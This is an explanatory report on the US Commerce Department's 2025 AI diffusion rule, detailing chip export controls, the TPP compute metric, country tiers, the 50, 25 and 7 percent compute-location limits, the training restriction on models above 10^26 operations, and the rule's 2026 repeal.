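# The compute-location limits of the 2025 US AI diffusion rule, their repeal, and what replaced them

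## How US export rules come to govern where AI data centers are built

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, which governed which countries could receive advanced AI chips and how many. It offered large cloud companies a special worldwide status if they kept most of their computing power at home or in a short list of partner countries. A US company with that status would have had to keep at least half in the United States. US export law had never before limited where a company could install its own computing power, according to a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed it on November 19, 2026, in a new regulation about renting chips over a network.

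Export controls apply to shipments, but they can also determine where a company trains its models, because nearly all advanced AI chips fall under US export law, including those made abroad. Training one of the largest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips working together. A company may have the land, electricity and money for a data center in some country, but it can't equip the data center without permission to send the chips there.

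### Why US law reaches the chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its authority covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between two parties inside a foreign country. For example, BIS can require a license when a data center owner in Malaysia sells its servers to another Malaysian company.

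American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them. BIS applies US export rules to these chips through a foreign direct product rule. Under the version in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a chip made abroad is subject to US law if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself such a product. Most advanced chips depend on at least some US software or technology, according to Gibson Dunn, so very few fall outside the rule. The diffusion rule applied this test to chips bound for any country. BIS kept that worldwide reach when it repealed most of the rest of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

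Gibson Dunn argues that BIS has extended its foreign direct product rules well beyond what it can enforce abroad. That is a serious weakness against smugglers and shell companies, but it matters much less for companies like Microsoft or Amazon, which can hardly ignore BIS.

A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, and the exporter has to apply for it. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying. When a license is required, BIS usually announces in advance how it will treat applications. A presumption of approval means officials will approve an application unless they have a reason to refuse, and a presumption of denial means the reverse. Neither presumption guarantees the outcome, and even a presumption of approval leaves the exporter with paperwork, a wait and some risk of refusal.

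The diffusion rule and the regulation that repealed it were both issued as interim final rules, which an agency puts into force before opening them to public comment. BIS (2025) published the diffusion rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on January 15, 2025, two days after it took effect, and had received 67 comments by mid-May.

### Measuring computing power

BIS sets its limits in computing power and not in numbers of chips, because individual chips differ so much in strength, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains. The unit is total processing performance, or TPP. Its definition sits in entry 3A090 of the US control list, the entry for advanced chips, which BIS rewrote in October 2023 through BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is short:

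TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Neural network computation consists mostly of these operations. The factor of 2 is there because each operation has two arithmetic steps. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on.

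Nvidia's H100 is the usual yardstick. Nvidia gives its peak speed on 16-bit numbers as about 989 trillion arithmetic operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824, usually rounded to 15,800. The H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is the same. Using smaller numbers therefore does not by itself raise a chip's score.

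Dividing any TPP figure by 15,800 turns it into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total TPP. Two figures matter most:

- The diffusion rule let BIS license 790 million TPP to most countries for 2025 to 2027. Divided by 15,800, that is 50,000 H100s.
- The regulation of November 2026 has a threshold of 12 million TPP, above which a data center serving Chinese companies needs a license. That is about 760 H100s. The press rounded it to 750, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

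These counts are in H100-equivalents. If a newer chip has twice the TPP of an H100, 790 million TPP covers only 25,000 of them. TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance, not memory, so Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, has the same TPP.

The diffusion rule also controlled the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of unpublished AI models whose training had taken at least 10^26 operations. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, one H100 would need about 1.17 million days to perform that many, and 50,000 H100s would need 23 days. Real training runs get perhaps a third to a half of peak speed, so seven to ten weeks is more realistic for 50,000 chips. The diffusion rule let a single buyer import 1,700 H100s a year without a license. With that many, the same training would take almost two years at peak speed and more like four to six in practice. A cap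 on chips therefore limits the kind of model that anyone can train in a place, even if the regulation never mentions training.

BIS was looking at much larger sites than this. Its ceiling for a company with approval to build in one named country was to rise to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set those ceilings about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought the most advanced models would need. This implies that BIS expected frontier training at the end of 2027 to take well over 320,000 H100s.

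### The controls in force before January 2025

BIS began restricting AI chip exports in October 2022, targeting China. It controlled four technologies in which the United States and its allies had a clear lead: the chips, the software used to design them, the machines used to make them, and the parts of those machines. The government's main stated worry was China's use of AI for military modernization and surveillance.

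A year later, in October 2023, BIS widened the controls to require a license for exports of advanced chips to China and roughly 40 other countries. The requirement covered three of BIS's country groups, with exemptions for some allies: D:1 (countries of national security concern), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). The Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, are in D:4, so under a control aimed at China, an American company needed a license to send advanced chips to a large AI data center in Abu Dhabi.

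The 2023 rule also barred companies headquartered in China from receiving the chips through subsidiaries in other countries. But BIS did not expressly address renting, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, and Chinese companies appeared free to rent time abroad on chips they could not lawfully buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of advanced AI chips.

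Chip exports to most countries, though, needed no license. An American cloud company could send any number of H100s to Poland, India, Switzerland, Malaysia or Brazil.

In the countries that did need licenses, supplying a large data center took many separate applications. In October 2024 BIS introduced the data-center validated end user program to avoid this. A validated end user is a buyer whom BIS has vetted in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without a separate license each time. To qualify, data center operators had to go through one demanding review. The program did not restrict how a company divided its computing power between countries. The diffusion rule split the program into two kinds of approval, and BIS abolished it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

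### The diffusion rule's three country groups

Under the diffusion rule, BIS required a license by default to send advanced chips to any country, then eased that requirement substantially for some buyers and partly for others. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described this as a shift from a simple line around China and a few other countries to a system that dictated where chips could go and in what numbers, although the earlier controls already covered about 40 countries. The purpose, according to National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), was to ensure that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries."

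How much freedom a buyer got back depended on its country.

The approved countries, which the press called Tier 1, were the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A license exception allowed unlimited chip shipments to these countries once the buyer had signed a certification about how it would use the chips. BIS chose these countries because it judged that their governments already had measures to stop chips leaking to adversaries and that their companies would use advanced AI in ways that served US interests. The exception also depended on where the owner's parent company had its headquarters, so it did not cover a data center in Paris if the parent was headquartered in India.

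The embargoed countries (Tier 3) were Macau and the members of group D:5, a little over twenty states that include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The diffusion rule kept the existing presumption of denial for these countries. The presumption also covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them, wherever that company wanted to build.

All other countries, which made up most of the world, were in the middle tier, Tier 2. They included the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, but also India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and even members of NATO and the European Union such as Poland. According to Gibson Dunn, the US government believed that these countries had not yet adopted controls on AI chips like those of the approved countries. The change was abrupt for many of them because their companies had not needed a license before.

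A buyer in a middle country had several ways to get chips:

- It could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, the 1,700 H100s of the example above, under a license exception for small orders. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the overwhelming majority of chip orders as smaller than this.
- For more, it could apply for a license, with a presumption of approval until the country as a whole had reached its allocation of 790 million TPP. After that BIS would refuse. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and security could get the allocation doubled, to about 100,000 H100s.
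- It could apply for national status (National Validated End User authorization in the regulation), which let a company build in one named country up to the ceiling of 320,000 H100-equivalents.

An American cloud company could also seek universal status (Universal Validated End User authorization), which was open only to companies from approved countries. It let the holder build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries without a license for each shipment. Chips that went to holders of either status did not count against the host country's allocation (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), so in principle Microsoft could build in Poland without using up Poland's allocation of 50,000 chips. In return, universal status came with location limits, which required the holder to keep fixed shares of its worldwide computing power in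 the United States and the other approved countries.

### Timeline

The diffusion rule took effect at once, but BIS gave companies 120 days from publication to comply and dropped enforcement two days before that period ended. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months but was never enforced, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

- January 13, 2025: the diffusion rule takes effect.
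- May 13, 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- May 15, 2025: the planned compliance date.
- March 2026: the Commerce Department withdraws a draft successor.
- November 19, 2026: the repeal takes effect, as part of the new regulation on remote access to chips.

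## The 50, 25 and 7 percent limits and whom they bound

The location limits fill one paragraph of the diffusion rule, paragraph 6 of supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations. The supplement is the list of conditions that BIS (2025) attached to universal and national status, and paragraph 6 applied only to companies with universal status. Such a company could place:

- at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the approved countries
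- at most 7 percent in any one country outside the approved countries
- at most 50 percent outside the United States, if it was a US company

Each limit was a share of the company's own worldwide computing power, so a company at its limit in the UAE had to own more chips elsewhere before it could add any there.

### What BIS counted, and when

The 25 and 7 percent limits applied to every company with universal status, including Japanese and French cloud companies as well as Microsoft. The 50 percent limit applied only to US companies. A French company did not have to keep any chips in France. It could have put three quarters of its fleet in Norway and the rest in middle countries, using at least four of them to stay within the 7 percent limit.

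BIS counted chips at or above the level of entry 3A090.a on the US control list. A chip reaches that level if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. The H100 is far above that level. Weaker chips didn't count, either at home or abroad. Chips counted regardless of who designed them, so a cloud company had to include qualifying chips of its own design along with those it bought from Nvidia.

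BIS measured the shares in TPP, so a company close to its limit abroad could have sent its older, weaker chips there and kept the newer ones at home, because each weaker chip would use less of the share.

The fleet consisted of the chips owned by the company and "all its subsidiary and parent entities," so chips in a foreign data center would still have counted if the company had put the data center into a subsidiary. It is less clear whether sister companies' chips counted. In the diffusion rule's license exception for chip manufacturing, BIS defined a firm to include "other subsidiaries of the same parent," but it left those words out of paragraph 6. BIS could have argued that sister companies' chips counted anyway, because a parent owns whatever its subsidiaries own. Paragraph 6 also sets no ownership percentage at which a joint venture becomes a subsidiary.

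The percentage limits also counted chips exported before 2025. BIS left those chips out of the country allocations, but paragraph 6 has no such exclusion, so a company that already had a large data center in Singapore started with part of its 7 percent limit there already used.

A company could not "transfer or install" more than the permitted share. Chips shipped to a country therefore counted toward the limit there even before they were installed, and the company had to include them in its reports to BIS.

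Those accounts were due every February 1 and August 1, and the 50 percent limit applied "as measured on the reporting dates," so a US company had to have half its computing power at home on those two days. It could apparently have fallen below half in between, for example by taking a large delivery in Norway in March and an equally large one in Texas in July. The sentence with the 25 and 7 percent limits doesn't mention reporting dates, so the natural reading is that those limits applied every day of the year. All three limits appear without dates in the preamble (the explanatory part) of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

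The reporting paragraph appears to contain a drafting error. One part required a list of the chips installed at each facility, but only for facilities in approved countries, so it missed the middle countries where the 25 and 7 percent limits applied. BIS could still have checked the shares, because another part required a breakdown of the company's total computing power everywhere except the embargoed countries.

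Gibson Dunn compared the limits with the Commerce Department's efforts to get leading chip manufacturers to build more of their factories in the United States. The comparison fits the 50 percent limit, but it fits the other two less well, since a company could meet those two without placing any chips in the United States.

### A fleet of one million chips

Take a US company with universal status whose chips add up to 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, or 15.8 billion TPP. It could have distributed them within these bounds:

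| Location | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The 18 partner countries together | 0 | 500,000 |
| Any one partner country | 0 | 500,000 |
| All middle countries together | 0 | 250,000 |
| Any one middle country | 0 | 70,000 |
| Embargoed countries | 0 | 0 |

The company could not have reached all of these maximums at once. A chip in the UAE would have been outside both the approved countries and the United States, so it would have counted toward both the 25 and 50 percent limits. If the company had put 250,000 H100-equivalents in middle countries, it would have had room for only another 250,000 in partner countries.

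To use the full 250,000, the company would have needed at least four middle countries, for example 70,000 each in the UAE, India and Brazil and 40,000 in Poland. Partner countries had no per-country limit, so it could have put 500,000 in Norway alone, more than seven times its limit in the UAE.

Because the limits were percentages of a company's total computing power, upgrading its chips in the US also raised its limits abroad. Replacing 100,000 H100s in Texas with the same number of chips twice as powerful would have raised the company's total to 1,100,000 H100-equivalents and its limit in the UAE from 70,000 to 77,000.

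### The fleet behind a foreign campus

The same arithmetic gives a general test for any site in a middle country. Call the company's computing power in that country C and its worldwide computing power F. The 7 percent limit requires

C ≤ 0.07 × F, and therefore F ≥ C / 0.07 ≈ 14.3 × C.

Under the 7 percent limit, a company needed about 13.3 times as much compute in the rest of the world as in the country where the limit applied. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total compute in the United States, or about 7.1 times the amount in that country. To put 100,000 H100-equivalents in the UAE, a US company therefore needed a total of about 1.43 million, with at least 714,000 in the United States.

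Companies usually describe large campuses by their electric power. If all of a company's chips delivered the same TPP per watt, the 7 percent limit on TPP was also a 7 percent limit on power. Putting 1 gigawatt (GW) in one middle country therefore required a worldwide fleet of at least 14.3 GW, and a 5 GW campus required about 71 GW.

New campuses usually get the newest chips, which makes the ratio worse. If the chips at the foreign campus deliver twice as much TPP per watt as the rest of the fleet, the company needs about 26.6 GW elsewhere to support a 1 GW campus, instead of 13.3 GW. Older chips at the foreign site would improve the ratio, but few companies would want to use them in a flagship campus.

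Adding campuses in other middle countries requires a smaller increase in the fleet than the first campus did. Under the 25 percent limit, the fleet F must be at least four times the total number of chips in all middle countries. Three campuses of 100,000 chips, each in a different middle country, therefore require a fleet of 1.2 million. The first campus alone already required 1.43 million under the 7 percent limit, so the second and third needed no extra chips at home. A fourth would raise the middle-country total to 400,000 and the required fleet to 1.6 million.

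For a campus in a partner country, only the 50 percent limit mattered. A US company that put 100,000 H100-equivalents in Norway needed as many in the United States, for a total of 200,000. The same campus in the UAE required a total about seven times as large because of the 7 percent limit.

These limits rose in proportion to the company's total fleet. If the fleet in the example had doubled to 2 million, its limit in one middle country would have doubled to 140,000, without any application to BIS. The percentage limits also had no end date, whereas BIS set the country allocations and the national-status ceilings only through 2027. A company already at 7 percent in the UAE had to install about 13 chips elsewhere before adding each new one there. Chips on order didn't count, because the company didn't yet own them.

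The 7 percent limit prevented any single company from concentrating its computing power in one middle country, but none of the limits capped the total a country could host. If ten companies with universal status each had a million H100-equivalents, they could together have placed 700,000 in the UAE, enough to make it a major location for AI computing.

### Rented chips, outside operators and shrinking fleets

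Many data centers involve several companies. One may own the building, another the chips, and a third may run the site and rent out capacity. BIS made the owner of the chips responsible for applying for universal or national status, and paragraph 6 is also based on who owns the chips.

Rented chips therefore counted in the fleet of the company that owned them, not the company that used them. An AI company that rented all its chips had no fleet for this purpose. It could have rented 200,000 chips in the UAE without being subject to paragraph 6, although a separate condition restricted training the largest models there. The owner of those chips needed its own permission to have them in the UAE, and if that permission was universal status, the site counted toward the owner's 7 percent limit.

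Renting could also work against a company. A cloud company with universal status that owned 700,000 H100-equivalents and rented another 300,000 in Texas would serve its customers from a million chips, but its limit in any one middle country would be 7 percent of 700,000, or 49,000. A sale and leaseback, in which a company sells its chips to an investor and rents them back, would presumably have had the same effect, which gave companies a reason to sell their foreign chips and keep their domestic ones. Paragraph 6 has no definition of "owned" that would settle how to treat such leases.

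When the owner of the chips hired another company to run them, BIS required both companies to be authorized, and the operator needed the same kind of status as the owner, universal or national. Suppose an Emirati company buys chips for a site in Abu Dhabi and hires a US cloud company to run it. The Emirati company can't get universal status because its headquarters is in a middle country, so it applies for national status in the UAE. Under the regulation's wording, the US operator then needs national status there as well, even if it already has universal status. BIS's preamble requires only that both companies have a validated end user authorization.

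The Emirati company owns the chips in that example, so they don't count toward the US company's 7 percent limit. An American cloud company could therefore have run a larger site in the UAE than it could have owned there. Its partner would have faced the national-status ceiling, which was a fixed amount of computing power regardless of the American company's fleet.

A fleet can also shrink at home. Return to the company with a million H100-equivalents, and suppose it has used all its room abroad: 500,000 in the United States, 250,000 in partner countries and 250,000 in middle countries, including 70,000 in the UAE. It then retires 100,000 old chips in Virginia. Its foreign sites haven't changed, but its total has fallen to 900,000, and all three shares are now above their limits:

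- 55.6 percent of its computing power is outside the United States
- 27.8 percent is in middle countries
- 7.8 percent is in the UAE

The company would probably breach the 50 percent limit if its share were still too high on the next February 1 or August 1, because compliance is measured on those dates. The 25 and 7 percent limits prohibit transferring or installing chips, and the company has done neither, so it could argue that it has not broken them until it next ships a chip to a middle country. BIS might have disagreed, since that reading would let a company build up its home fleet, fill its foreign sites and then sell the home chips.

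The company could get back within the limits by installing 100,000 new H100-equivalents in the United States or by moving 50,000 there from middle countries, including at least 7,000 from the UAE. It would have had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under its universal status. It would also have had to report any failure to meet the conditions, and BIS could have revoked the status for noncompliance. These rules suggest that a careful company would have stayed some way below the limits, so its usable share in one middle country would have been less than 7 percent in practice.

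### Who had to accept the limits

A US company that never applied for universal status faced no location limits. It could have put every chip it owned in Norway under the license exception for approved countries. If BIS rejected a company's application, the company faced no new license requirement and remained eligible for ordinary licenses.

Universal status was attractive because a single approval covered most of the world. The status had no TPP ceiling, as the law firm Perkins Coie explained in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS intended to decide complete applications within 30 days and promised to attach no conditions to the original approval beyond those in supplement no. 10.

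Those conditions were demanding, though. BIS required the company to show that it could run large data centers securely and comply with US export law. The company could have no ties to the foreign military and intelligence bodies that the export rules single out. Even a non-American company had to follow US restrictions on investment in Chinese technology. It also had to stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in embargoed countries.

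By January 15, 2026, its data centers had to meet security requirements modeled on FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified data in commercial clouds, and an accredited assessor had to certify them every year. The physical rules included a ban on windows in the server rooms and a 15-minute response to intrusion alarms, unless the company used guards on constant patrol.

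A company with Universal status also had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data center, and BIS could impose extra conditions for entry into a country.

National status carried most of the same security and vetting conditions, but its one-country ceiling replaced the location limits. Gibson Dunn described it as a route for entities in middle countries. BIS's preamble opened it more broadly, "with certain limitations", to companies from anywhere except the embargoed countries, and Perkins Coie read it the same way. On that reading, a US company could choose either status.

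The choice depended mainly on the size of its fleet. The table gives the national-status ceiling for each quarter and the worldwide fleet size at which 7 percent would equal that ceiling. The figures in the last two columns are rounded.

| Period | National-status ceiling (million TPP) | H100-equivalents | Fleet at which 7 percent is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 | 570,000 |
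| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 | 860,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 | 1.14 million |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 1.43 million |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 | 1.71 million |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 2.43 million |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 3.14 million |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 3.86 million |
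| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 | 4.57 million |

A company with fewer chips than the figure in the last column could put more of them in a given middle country under national status than under universal status. In 2027, a US company with a million H100-equivalents could have had 320,000 in the UAE under national status and 70,000 under universal status. So the 7 percent limit was least attractive to smaller companies with one big foreign project, which could use national status instead.

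The ceiling for each quarter applied to all the chips a company had installed, including those from earlier quarters. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could add only 20,000 in the next quarter, when the ceiling was 120,000. Chips that failed, or that the company sold or moved away, no longer counted. Each company had its own ceiling, so four companies with national status in the UAE could have had 1.28 million H100-equivalents there by 2027.

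National status was burdensome for a worldwide business, which had to apply separately for each country. The company had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers and show how it could verify that the chips were still in the country. BIS's example was to time how long signals take to travel to nearby secure servers. BIS could also wait for assurances from the host government before approving the application. A cloud company with data centers in 30 middle countries would have needed 30 applications and perhaps 30 sets of negotiations.

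A company probably couldn't have combined universal and national status to escape the limits. Paragraph 6 applies to a company "with UVEU status" (universal status) and covers all the chips it owns, whatever permission it used to export them. If the company had universal status for Poland and India and national status for a large campus in the UAE, the UAE chips would still have counted toward its 7 and 25 percent limits. BIS did not address this case directly, but the wording is hard to read any other way.

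### The same site in Norway and in the UAE

Suppose a US company wants to install 100,000 H100s, about 1.58 billion TPP, in either Norway, an approved country, or the UAE, a middle country.

In Norway the license exception for approved countries is enough. The company signs a single certification, which includes a promise not to pass the chips on to companies from outside the approved countries without permission. The supplier has to send the certification to BIS once the company's purchases reach 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, so BIS would know about this site. But BIS doesn't have to approve anything, and the size of the company's US fleet doesn't matter unless the company also has universal status.

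That exception is not available in the UAE. The exception for small orders is available, but at 1,700 H100s a year the company would need 59 years to fill the site. BIS counted each buyer by its ultimate parent, so setting up several subsidiaries would not have multiplied the limit. However, an owner from an approved country could count a shipment against the yearly limit of a different company that would operate the chips. With ten separate local operators, the company might have reached 17,000 chips a year, and filling the site would still have taken about six years.

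Ordinary licenses could supply more, at least until the country reached its allocation. The UAE's allocation was enough for half the site, and only if nobody else in the country received licensed chips. If the Emirati government gave Washington the assurances needed to double the allocation, the project would just fit, but it would use up everything the country could get by license for three years. Shipments under the small-order exception would not have counted toward the allocation, since BIS counted only the chips it had licensed.

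| Route | 100,000 H100s in Norway | 100,000 H100s in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for approved countries | Whole site, after one certification | Not available |
| Exception for small orders | Not needed | About 1,700 a year per buyer |
| Ordinary licenses | Presumption of approval | 50,000 for the whole country, or 100,000 with government assurances |
| National status | Not needed | 40,000 in early 2025, the whole site from the fourth quarter of 2025 |
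| Universal status | US company needs a fleet of at least 200,000 | Company needs a fleet of at least 1.43 million |

For most companies, then, national status was the realistic way to build such a site in the UAE. The location limits would have permitted it only for a company with a very large fleet elsewhere. With universal status, that company would not have had to apply country by country, and the amount it could build in the UAE would have kept growing as it built at home.

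### Licenses for US companies in middle countries

The entry for ordinary licenses in the UAE is uncertain because BIS wrote two policies for reviewing applications that both cover a US company building in a middle country. Under the approval clause, officials presume approval for shipments to approved countries "or to entities headquartered in" them. Under the allocation clause, they presume approval for shipments to a middle country until the country reaches its allocation, and refuse after that.

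Suppose the UAE has used up its allocation, and Microsoft applies for a license to send another 10,000 H100s to its own data center in Abu Dhabi. Officials should presume approval because Microsoft is headquartered in an approved country, but they should also refuse because the chips are going to a middle country with no allocation left.

If the approval clause controls, a US company could have built in middle countries under ordinary licenses, with no fixed cap and no duty to keep any share of its chips in the United States. It would then have had much less reason to accept universal status and the location limits that came with it.

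The wording favors the approval clause. A US company building in Norway already qualifies for the presumption because of the site's location, so the reference to headquarters matters only when a company from an approved country builds elsewhere. Applying the allocation clause to Microsoft in Abu Dhabi would leave that reference with almost no effect. BIS's preamble also describes the country allocations as a limit on end users headquartered outside the approved countries. Perkins Coie similarly put companies from approved countries under the presumption of approval and applied the allocations to "all other exports."

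Other evidence suggests that location was supposed to decide the matter. BIS's heading for the allocation clause refers to "all other destinations," and BIS counted all the chips licensed to a destination toward that country's allocation, including those that went to American buyers. The preamble also isn't a reliable guide to details. In the same passage, BIS describes adding up licensed chips within "a given calendar year," but the regulation uses a cumulative total from 2025. Where a preamble and a regulation conflict, the regulation prevails.

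The FAQ on the BIS website came closest to reconciling the two clauses. It gave the example of a "company ABC" with neither universal nor national status. Any computing power BIS licensed to ABC would count against the host country's allocation until ABC obtained national status.

That explains how BIS would count chips, but not how it would treat an American applicant once the allocation was full. BIS also didn't specify where ABC had its headquarters, and the two clauses depend on that.

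The two clauses are consistent if a company's headquarters determines how officials treat its application and the chips' location determines whether they count toward a country's allocation. Microsoft's licensed chips in the UAE would then use up the UAE's allocation, but once it was gone, officials would still presume approval for Microsoft and would refuse an Emirati company. This is probably the best reading of the regulation as a whole, but it's awkward because American companies could have exhausted an allocation that limited only their local competitors.

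An Emirati company building in Norway could not use the exception for approved countries because its headquarters were in the UAE. It qualified for the presumption of approval because the site was in Norway, but the allocation clause also treated it as a buyer from a middle country, subject to a cap. Norway had no allocation, so officials had no number to apply. The company might have preferred to seek national status in Norway, which was open to it and had a definite ceiling.

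Even on the reading most favorable to US companies, ordinary licenses were poorly suited to building a very large campus. An applicant had to submit a purchase order or an equivalent contract, BIS would generally license only the quantity in that order, and the license normally expired after a year. A company building in stages would have had to apply again for each stage, and officials could reconsider the sensitivity of the destination and the amount of computing power each time.

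## The separate limit on where the largest models could be trained

The location limits counted chips regardless of how a company used them. BIS restricted training separately, in paragraph 7 of the same supplement. A US company could have kept far less than 7 percent of its chips in the UAE and still have needed BIS's permission to train a very large model there. The location limits did not cover companies with national status, but those companies also had to accept paragraph 7.

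Under BIS's rule, a company with either status could not, without BIS authorization, train a controlled model "in whole or in part" at a site outside the approved countries. It also could not rent out chips to train such a model for a company headquartered outside them. Both prohibitions extended to the company's parents and subsidiaries. A controlled model was, roughly, one with unpublished weights whose training took at least 10^26 operations.

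The rental prohibition depended on where the customer was headquartered, regardless of where the chips were. Even with universal status, Microsoft could not have rented chips in Texas to an Indian company to train a controlled model.

There is some doubt about whether the rule barred the opposite case, in which a US cloud company rents chips in Abu Dhabi to OpenAI. The rental prohibition does not apply because the customer is American. The cloud company could argue that the site prohibition does not apply either, because OpenAI is doing the training. But BIS wrote of a company training a model "as Infrastructure-as-a-Service" (renting out computing power), so it seems to have regarded the cloud company as training the model too, and would probably have applied the site prohibition.

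BIS gave no standard for deciding whether to authorize training elsewhere.

### Which models counted

BIS controlled these models through a new control list entry, 4E091. The 10^26 operations include later training, such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for particular uses), as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) also notes. Collecting and curating the training data does not count.

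BIS used the number of operations used to train a model as a proxy for its ability and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It chose 10^26 because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little.

Published weights were exempt, whatever the model's size. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. Two notes to the entry extended the exemption to some closed models.

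Note 2 moves the threshold. It exempts a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on a set of widely used benchmarks. If that number is N, then

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and N.

If a company published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and nobody could match it with fewer, closed models below 3 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. A developer could classify its own model, ask BIS to classify it, or rely on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department.

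BIS's preamble describes this exemption differently, as covering closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open one. For example, a closed model might use 2 × 10^26 operations but perform worse than an open model that used 5 × 10^25. It would be exempt under the preamble's description but controlled under the note, because its developer used more operations than were needed to match the open model. The note also doesn't specify whose methods determine how many operations a developer "needs." BIS believed that closed developers had private techniques for getting more ability out of the same computation. If the number needed assumes those techniques, it is lower and the threshold moves less.

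Under Note 1, a company could take a published model, train it further in private and keep the result outside the control, as long as the additional training used no more than a fixed number of operations or 25 percent of N, whichever was higher. The preamble gives the fixed number as 2 × 10^25. Perkins Coie and ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* both give 2.5 × 10^25, which is a quarter of 10^26 and probably the intended figure.

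An open-weight developer could still have had trouble training a model in a middle country. A model above the threshold has closed weights until the developer publishes them, so training it in Abu Dhabi looks like training a controlled model. BIS ended the supplement with an exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code," but that protects publishing and does not clearly cover the months of training beforehand.

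### The threshold and actual models

No model available in January 2025 reached the threshold. According to Perkins Coie, it was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading open-weight model of 2024.

The first model above the threshold was probably xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing power behind AI models, has estimated that training Grok 3 took several times 10^26 operations. xAI trained it in Memphis, Tennessee, so paragraph 7 would not have prevented the training. But the weights would have been a controlled item, and xAI would have needed a license or an exception to send them abroad.

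The leading US developers rarely publish operation counts, so estimates for later models are rough, but chip arithmetic gives a good idea. At realistic speeds, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about three and a half to five weeks. A cluster of 320,000, the national-status ceiling for 2027, would take seven to eleven days. Any company training a new flagship model on clusters this size easily passes 10^26, so by 2026 the threshold would have covered most of the largest closed models, unless Note 2 had raised it.

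Note 2 might not have raised the threshold, because strong open models can take relatively little compute to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model, published in December 2024, which is well under 10^26 operations even at the chips' peak speed. An open model like that doesn't raise the threshold, however good it is, because N stays below 10^26. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold by amending the regulation from time to time.

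### What a company could still do abroad

Running a finished model, which the industry calls inference, remained unrestricted. A company with either status could sell access to its models from a data center in Abu Dhabi, or rent out the chips there to customers to run their own models. BIS wrote that it would prohibit these activities only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

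Paragraph 7 also allowed a company to fine-tune a controlled model in a middle country, as long as the fine-tuning took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. This limit was separate from the 25 percent threshold in Note 1, which determined whether a model built on published weights was controlled at all.

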